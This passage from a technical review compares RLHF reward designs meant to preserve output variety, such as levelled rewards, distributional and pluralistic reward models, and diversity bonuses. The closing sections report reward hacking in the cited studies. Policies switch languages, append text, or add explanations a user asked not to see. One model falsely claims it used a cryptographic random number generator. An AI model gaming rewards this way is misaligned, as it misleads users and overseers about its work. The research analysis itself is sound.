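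The transformation may even reduce variety on some prompts. A flatter reward moves the policy less, so Wang and colleagues needed smaller values of β to reach the same divergence. For helpfulness, they used values as low as about 0.09 with the original scores and 0.02 with the transformed ones. On a prompt where all the answers score close to r₀, the transformation halves the margins, but cutting β from 0.09 to 0.02 more than offsets this, so the policy would end up narrower than under the original reward.

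Both parts of the transformation matter. Subtracting r₀ alone made no difference, as expected, because a constant cancels in the formula for the optimal policy. Applying the curve without subtracting r₀ made results worse, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point, so the curve starts to flatten at an arbitrary level.

With two rewards, adding the log-sigmoids favors responses that are good in both respects. Suppose one response beats the reference responses 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their original scores have the same sum, but with the transformed rewards and β = 0.1, the balanced response is favored by about 400 to 1. Adding transformed rewards can also change which response best-of-n picks, whereas transforming a single reward can't, because the log-sigmoid preserves the order of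 the scores.

### Rewards with a floor and a ceiling

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid itself, σ(r − r₀), as the reward, a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR). This reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats the reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. They argue that limiting the reward makes training more stable, because the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, has difficulty learning very large rewards. They do not argue that it makes outputs more varied.

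As the table shows, a sigmoid flattens differences among bad answers as well as among good ones. It still separates good answers from bad, but at β = 0.1 it can raise the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of at most about 22,000. That may not be enough if there are very many bad answers.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the resulting policies with the fine-tuned model from which training started. After one epoch, the policy trained on the original scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1%. PAR reached 70.8%, rescaling the scores by their running minimum and maximum reached 67.0%, and the log-sigmoid reached 47.6%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%, so limiting the reward isn't enough. The limits may have failed because they rise with the policy's scores.

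A baseline that loses nearly every comparison has broken down, so these results mostly show which rewards kept PPO stable. Fu and colleagues compared the methods by win rate, benchmark score and response length, none of which measures variety.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation may also have reduced PAR's effect. If every response in a group scores 2 to 4 points above the reference response, the sigmoid compresses their rewards into the range from 0.88 to 0.98, and the division then stretches them back to the usual spread. A developer who wants to protect variety with a reward that levels off would need to leave out that division.

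### The cost of a weaker signal

The main objection to levelling off is that it also weakens the signal for real improvement. Under the log-sigmoid, going from 4 to 5 points above the reference response adds 0.011 to the reward instead of 1. If the extra point reflects a better proof or a clearer explanation, the policy gets almost no extra reward for producing it.

Razin and colleagues support this objection theoretically by showing that low reward variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. They also found that the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another. A levelled reward could likewise work well early in a training run and badly later, because it is steep while most responses fall short of the reference response and nearly flat once most of them beat it. Raising r₀ during training would restore the signal, but it would also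 restore the pressure to narrow the model's outputs.

The lost signal is useful only to the extent that the scorer can rank the best responses correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among high-reward responses matters most for reinforcement learning. Its initial rubrics agreed with a ground-truth judge on 66.2% of comparisons in the low-reward region but only 40.3% in the high-reward region. Revising the rubrics with four pairs of excellent responses raised high-reward agreement to 49.2%, and the trained policies also improved. Flattening the top of the scale would lose some of that improvement. With the initial rubrics, though, the distinctions at the top were so unreliable that flattening them would probably have done little harm.

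*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies groups in which all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. Adding scores from a reward model raised the average result of Qwen3-4B from 38.7 to 40.2, so distinctions within a tied group can carry useful information. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the attempts more varied, lowered the average to 38.1. The objection is therefore serious for tasks on which a policy still has a lot to learn. It matters much less when the prompt asks for cat names, but neither the log-sigmoid nor PAR distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

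### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward that levels off is still a single number, so it can't show whether people agree. A story that everyone rates 5 on a scale of 1 to 9 has the same average as one that gets equal numbers of 1s and 9s.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on all pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives a low score to information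 about the grants, although this information matters a great deal to a minority of users.

Their alternative predicts how scores for a response vary across hidden contexts. In one version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the negative log probability that a score drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. Another version gives probabilities to a fixed list of scores and adds up the probability of every combination in which a wins, counting ties as half.

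The mean alone would be a poor reward for preserving variety. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea and both standard deviations are 1, the loss is lowest when the means are 0.74 apart. If both standard deviations are 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which at β = 0.1 makes coffee billions of times as likely as tea. One comparison determines only the ratio of the gap to the spread, so the network needs other comparisons to distinguish a large disagreement from a small difference in quality.

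Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward model on both sets of labels combined, without marking which set each label came from. The method detected the disagreement, since the text explained only 53% of the variation in scores for the combined set, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

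They then used the spread to make the reward cautious, scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving one. The version with a list of scores did so on 32.1% of the prompts when it scored responses by the mean and 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

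Using a low quantile of the scores as the reward keeps bad answers out, but it could reduce variety on matters of taste. Suppose one story's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a more divisive story's have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Their 1st percentiles are 3.8 and 1.3, so at β = 0.1 the policy would almost never write the divisive story, even though its average score is higher. A high quantile would favor the divisive story, but it would also favor jailbreaks that some annotators find helpful.

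A developer could protect variety by giving the same reward to responses whose score distributions largely overlap. The policy would then keep the reference model's relative probabilities for those responses. Drawing a random score from each response's distribution every time would not have this effect, because the optimal policy depends only on the average reward.

### Ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a distribution, using a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the chances of each rating. Training maximizes the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. The loss is already zero if the chosen response always gets a 9 and the rejected one always an 8, so the best margin is finite even with a single label. But at β = 0.1, a one-point gap still multiplies the odds of the chosen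 response over the rejected one by about 22,000.

An optional second method uses labels to steer ratings towards 7–9 for good answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. This separates good answers from bad ones on a fixed scale, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Good answers can still get different ratings, because the training pushes the preferred one of two good answers towards 9.

The paper uses the average rating as the reward. Using the most likely rating instead would produce many ties and so preserve more of the reference model's variety, but it lowered benchmark performance by 8.7–17.5%. The paper leaves a penalty for uncertain ratings to future work, and such a penalty would have the same drawback as the low quantile. Like the work of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the paper tests reward models without training a policy on them, so neither shows whether predicting distributions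 makes outputs more varied.

### Serving the worst-off group

Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, and the reference model suggests each drink half the time. With one calibrated reward model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy suggests coffee 99.98% of the time. Several reward models could represent both groups.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then retraining each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. They then train the policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the KL penalty.

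Under the max-min objective, if each group gives its favorite drink a reward of 1 and the other drink 0, the optimal policy suggests each drink half the time. The 70/30 split doesn't affect this, and a 95/5 split wouldn't either. The policy can become narrow again if there is a compromise drink. If both groups give hot chocolate 0.6 and the reference model suggests all three drinks equally often, the optimal policy suggests hot chocolate 58% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01. These results follow because, as *MPO* (2025) notes, the max-min objective amounts to ordinary training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to the worst case.

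Small groups thus get as much protection as large ones, even if their annotators are careless or malicious. The method also has to compare rewards between groups to find the worst-off one, but Bradley-Terry scores from separate reward models have no common zero point, so adding 10 to every score in one group could change which group the policy tries to help.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model predicts a minority's choices poorly. When two groups of simulated users were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large as the second, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large.

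They then trained Tulu2-7B policies and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model. In one pair of groups, the max-min policy won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward model with a 10-to-1 majority won 55.1% and 45.1%. With equal groups, the single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0%, so the unbalanced data accounts for nearly half of the second group's gap. The remaining 8 points correspond to about four of the 50 test prompts.

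These experiments measured whether both groups liked the responses, not how varied the responses were. In a smaller test with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the max-min policy learned to write reviews that were both. It could have pleased both groups by writing the same short, positive review every time.

### Matching the split with a set of reward models

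In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce the 70/30 split. They give each reward model in a set a weight and require that, for every pair of responses, the reward models that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer that response. Reward models with a combined weight of 0.7 should therefore score coffee higher, and the rest should score tea higher. A developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and, for each request, picks a policy at random according to the weights. Users then get coffee about 70% of the time, even if each policy never varies its answer.

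The set of reward models can be small. If one drew k people at random and used their preferences as the reward models, the expected squared error on a pair of responses that splits people 70/30 would be 0.21/k. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that the number of reward models needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to reach an average squared error of ε. However, finding a perfectly matching set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt.

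Their practical method requires only the vote split on each pair, not a record of who cast each vote. It fits the first reward model to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, adjusting the weights each time. They built sets of eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four reward models were enough to match the votes on new prompts better than any single ranking could. A single ranking in effect predicts a unanimous vote on each pair, so its squared error on a 70/30 pair is at least 0.09.

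A set of reward models that represents every opinion might also represent harmful ones. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove reward models that disagree with people unusually often without losing much accuracy. This guarantee helps little where opinions are divided. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so the best possible ranking disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time, and the worst possible one about 63%. Under the theorem, a reward model is an outlier only if it disagrees more than twice as often as the best possible ranking, which here means more than about 74% of the time, and no reward model could disagree that often.

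To check that the reward models scored responses differently, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 sampled responses to 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly, though less so for the set trained on Reddit summaries. They used these rankings as a stand-in for fine-tuning the policies, so the variety of the final outputs remains untested. Each policy would also be trained on a single reward model, so it would still tend to settle on one of several equally good answers. Four such policies might give a user four different stories about a doctor, but a fifth request would probably return one of the same four.

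## Rewards that pay for difference among responses

A reward model usually scores one response at a time. It gives the tenth story about Dr. Amelia and her father the same score as the first, because the other nine are not part of its input. These scores don't reward a policy for spreading its probability across different answers. If two answers both score 1, a policy that gives each half the time gets an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that always gives the same one. Only the KL penalty or an entropy term in the objective distinguishes the two policies.

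Several methods instead make a response's reward depend on the other responses to the same prompt, so a good answer receives a lower reward when the policy already gives it often.

### Quality multiplied by distinctness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposes a method called Darling, which changes the reward inside an ordinary GRPO loop:

1. The policy generates eight responses to a prompt.
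2. A reward model scores the quality of each.
3. A classifier compares the responses in pairs and decides whether the two say essentially the same thing. A response's distinctness is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning.
4. The training program multiplies each quality score by the response's distinctness.
5. It subtracts the group's average from each product and updates the policy, without dividing by the standard deviation.

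Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a doctor and a close relative. Six of the eight stories are about Dr. Amelia and her father, one is about Dr. Okafor and his sister, and one is about a surgeon and her grandson. The reward model gives all eight a quality score of 1. Each Amelia story differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 2/7, or 0.29. The other two stories differ from all the rest, so each gets a reward of 1. The group's average is 0.46, which gives each Amelia story an advantage of −0.18 and each of the other two an advantage of 0.54. The update therefore makes stories about Dr. Amelia less likely, despite the equal quality scores.

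If two answers, A and B, are equally good, a reward for differing from other responses pushes the policy toward an even split and no further. An answer that the policy gives with probability p differs, on average, from a share 1 − p of the other responses. If the policy gives A 90% of the time, the average reward for difference is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so B becomes more common until both average 0.5.

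The method can't help on a prompt where the policy has collapsed completely. If all eight stories are about Dr. Amelia and her father, each has a distinctness of 0 and therefore a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

### What Darling gained

The main experiment used a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and 10,000 WildChat prompts, with β set to 0.001. Two of the baselines also favor rare responses. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) works on preference pairs, and the other is a version of GRPO that gives unlikely responses more reward. GPT-4o judged the first two tests in the table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test.

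| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO, unlikely responses favored | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |

Darling did best on every measure here, and it was the only method that kept as many distinct answers as the starting model. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while Darling raised it to 4.26. On Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, the smaller Darling model scored lower than GRPO (31.1% versus 33.9%), though the error ranges overlap.

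Much of Darling's gain in quality over GRPO comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation. GRPO without the division already reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts, which is about 60% of Darling's lead over GRPO on the first test and about 90% on the second. The gain in variety comes from the new reward, since GRPO without the division gave only 2.28 distinct answers. Dropping the division also increases the variety that the new reward produces. With the division put back, Darling gave 3.35 distinct answers instead of 5.49. One possible reason is that when all eight responses differ, distinctness no longer affects the reward, and the division again magnifies small errors in the quality scores.

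NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers favors Darling because its classifier was trained on the same collection of human labels as the classifier that supplied Darling's training reward, so the two probably share some mistakes. A measure of word variety that uses neither classifier also rose, but only from 92.8% under GRPO to 96.0% under Darling.

Darling also improved results in competition mathematics, where the reward was verifiable. Qwen3-4B trained with Darling solved 26.9% of problems in one attempt and 61.0% within 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% after GRPO. But a wrong answer in this setting has a quality of 0, so its reward is 0 however distinct it is, whereas a learned scorer might reward an unusual mistake.

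### Choosing and weighting pairs by rarity

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so a developer can encourage variety by changing which pairs it uses. The usual practice is to pair the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which considers more candidates for each half of the pair. A setting, ρ, controls how far their scores can be from the highest or lowest. With ρ at 30%, the preferred response is the rarest of those scoring in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the rejected response is the most common of those in the bottom 30%. At ρ = 0, DivPO reduces to the usual pairs.

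"Rare" can mean that the model assigns the response a low probability, that the response's words seldom appear in the pool, or that a language-model judge picks it as the most different. On a task of listing five keywords for a story, the first definition raised the number of unique words by 35.1% over the starting model, the second by 15.7% and the third by 2%. All three also led to a higher reward than the starting model's.

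Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The verifiable reward was 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise. The starting model named its character Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 characters from each policy and divided the number of different names, cities and jobs by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24.1% for the starting model, 8.5% after DPO on freshly generated responses, and 54.1% after DivPO on fresh responses. The fall under DPO is another case where variety shrank in practice even though valid outputs earned equal rewards. However, this was an easy setting for DivPO because training and testing used the same single prompt.

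The keyword experiment used a learned reward model on 5,000 story titles. At ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, and its average reward was 6.4% lower. The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs. DivPO's stories had 15% more unique words than DPO's and scored about 2% lower. Compared with stories from the starting model's own keywords, they had 6% more unique words and scored very slightly lower. For full stories, then, DivPO's advantage in unique words over DPO came mostly from avoiding the loss that DPO caused.

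In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep all the pairs but weight them. Their data come from a Reddit forum where several people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. They multiply the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for that prompt.

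If the policy can fit each pair separately, weighting a pair changes how fast the policy learns it but not where the loss is lowest. Weights matter more when pairs conflict. Suppose a conventional kind of story beats an unusual kind in 60 of 100 pairs. The margin with the lowest loss then favors the conventional kind by 0.41. If each win for the conventional kind counts half as much, the weighted tally becomes 30 to 40, and the margin with the lowest loss favors the unusual kind by 0.29.

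Chung and colleagues report that their best model, with eight billion parameters, produced stories about as varied as the human-written ones and close in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A human evaluation supported the result. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but a small change to the loss or better training stories fixed this. Unlike Darling, their method keeps the policy from earning a bonus through new ways of looking different, because the unusual stories are fixed texts that people wrote and readers liked.

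Length can also distort measures of rarity and diversity. A long response can score as rare because its total probability is low, even when its content is ordinary, and a short one can score as diverse because it repeats fewer words. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) therefore balances length as well as quality and diversity when selecting pairs of responses for training. Training on only 3,000 pairs increased variety in Llama and Olmo-2 models on four creative tasks, with small gains or losses in quality.

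### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that training favors an answer simply because it is already common. A small policy illustrates this by storing one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer and making probabilities proportional to exp(logit). Ordinary training changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the logit of the more probable one rises faster.

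If there are only two answers and both are correct, their probabilities don't change, because both advantages are zero. The drift requires a worse answer as well, or random variation in sampling. Suppose A and B are correct and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer has the other 20%. When training has reduced the wrong answer to about 1%, A has 78% and B has 21%. The gap keeps widening after that, but more and more slowly.

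When A and B have equal rewards, the average reward is the same however they share their probability. The drift therefore comes from the way this kind of update raises the average, and the paper goes too far in attributing the collapse to the objective. In the idealized training that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe, which adjusts probabilities directly, equal rewards cause no drift.

Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the policy's current probability of giving that answer. The probability then cancels out of the update, and each logit changes at the rate

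r(i) − p(i) × (sum of all rewards)

If answers A and B both have a reward of 1, and their probabilities are 90% and 10%, A's logit changes at a rate of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and B's at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The probabilities move closer until both are 50%.

The method estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the group. The table applies this to the eight stories from the earlier example. The last column gives the lowest quality score at which a one-off story would earn as much reward as an Amelia story with a score of 1.

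| Reward | Each of six Amelia stories | Each one-off story | Break-even quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Darling | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1.33 | 8 | 0.17 |
| The same, with frequencies below 0.2 raised to 0.2 | 1.33 | 5 | 0.27 |

The floor in the last row keeps a single rare answer from dominating the update, but it also weakens the correction. The best floor in the experiments varied with group size.

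The method did much better than GRPO when every acceptable answer was known in advance. On HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks a language model for all the hypotheses consistent with some data, policies trained with the method recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs, 90% of the three-dimensional structures and 61% of the logical programs, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. In molecule design, the method found 1,580 molecules with a reward above 0.85, while REINVENT found 418. But REINVENT found 1,614 above the same threshold in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on what appears to be much the same task, so a weak baseline may explain part of the lead.

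None of these rewards came from a model of human preferences, and a program could check exactly whether two answers were the same. For stories, that check would need a classifier, which would make errors. The method also requires rewards that are never negative, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Because the method makes probabilities proportional to rewards, many poor answers can together get more probability than a few good ones. If ten good answers each have a reward of 1 and 1,000 different bad ones each have a reward of 0.05, the bad answers get 83% of the probability, whereas they would get none if a verifier gave them a reward of 0.

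Darling handles that case better. Its bonus for rarity is large only while the policy produces a narrow range of answers. When ten equally good answers share the probability, each receives an average reward of 0.9, and an answer with a quality of 0.05 can receive at most 0.05, however rare it is.

### Matching a target distribution

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to match a distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward). Two equally good answers therefore have equal target probabilities, although the method doesn't reward difference directly. Here β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so the paper's setting of 15 corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 0.067.

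For each sampled response, training reduces the square of

log Z + log π(y) − β r(y)

where a small extra network estimates Z, the total that makes the target probabilities add up to one. If two equally good answers have targets of 50% but the policy gives them 90% and 10%, this quantity is 0.59 for the first and −1.61 for the second. Reducing the squares makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. Ordinary reward maximization would see no reason to change the split. (An answer that the policy never samples still gets no correction.)

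The version Zhu and colleagues train also multiplies the target by the reference probability. The target is then the usual KL-regularized optimum, reached through a different loss. The loss can therefore keep the probabilities of equally rewarded answers from drifting further apart, but it doesn't make those answers equally likely unless they already are under the reference model.

On six sets of mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 48.4% accuracy with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. With the 7B model, FlowRL led the other two methods by only three to four points, and on one of the six sets it scored ten points below GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice as varied as PPO's. But on HypoSpace, FlowRL recovered about as few valid answers as GRPO (13%, 27% and 11%). This fits FlowRL's target, which preserves the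 reference model's preferences among correct answers.

These results may not carry over to a learned scorer, because FlowRL divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before matching them. This preserves exact ties but can turn small differences into large ones. In the earlier example of five responses scoring between 0.90 and 0.91, the division put the best response 0.71 ahead of the next. Multiplying that gap by 15 gives target odds of about 40,000 to 1 in favor of the best. FlowRL also divides log probabilities by the number of tokens to keep training stable. This multiplies the effect of any reward gap by the length of the response, which would concentrate the exact solution even more on the best response.

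*GFlowRL* (2026) replaces the extra network with an estimate of Z from the sampled group, because the network was unstable when trained alongside a very large policy. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring groups directly. Its objective is based on determinantal point processes, which give a set of items a probability that approaches zero as any two of them become identical.

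### How policies game a diversity bonus

A policy rewarded for difference can learn to produce whichever kind is easiest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also tested a bonus for four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. In mathematics, the policy earned this bonus by switching languages or by adding text after the final answer. In one such addition, it described what it had learned and rated the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy on single attempts was slightly below GRPO's. In chat, the policy trained with the word-based bonus matched Darling on quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt.

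A classifier that compares meanings is harder to exploit, but the paper's examples suggest that it can still be exploited. In one, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is needed. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it suggests Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but every answer now includes a paragraph of reasons. The paper counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ. If the classifier does the same, it rewards the policy for explanations that this user asked not to see. When asked to pick a number, the trained model varies its choice more than before, but several answers also include the false claim that it used a cryptographic random number generator.

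The classifier agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs. If its errors were random and equally common in both directions, the Amelia stories in the worked example would have an average distinctness of 0.38 instead of 0.29, and the one-off stories 0.78 instead of 1. Random errors would shrink the bonus but not reverse it. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to exploit them, as happened when a Qwen judge rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for varied approaches to mathematics problems.

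Multiplying by distinctness is also risky with Bradley-Terry scores because they can be negative. If all eight stories had a quality score of −2, each Amelia story would get −0.57 and each one-off story −2, so the policy would learn to repeat itself. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt, which leaves ordinary training unchanged, can reverse the effect of the bonus. Developers therefore need to put the scores on a scale that starts at zero before multiplying.

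A quality gate deals with poor answers more directly. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives its bonus only to correct solutions and reduces the bonus during training, because on hard problems a different answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces correctness with a quality threshold that adapts to the prompt, and also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. Each response's bonus is its distance from the most similar other response in the group, so one close copy removes nearly all of it. Under Darling, a story with one copy among the other seven would still keep 6/7 of its reward. The gate is only as reliable as the scorer, so a response that the reward model overrates can pass it and receive the bonus too.

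All these measures may miss some kinds of repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still wrote stories that converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. For example, a story about Dr. Okafor and one about a surgeon's grandson can share no characters or events and still both open at a hospital bedside and end in reconciliation. A classifier that checks whether two responses tell the same story would probably label these as different and give both the full diversity reward.
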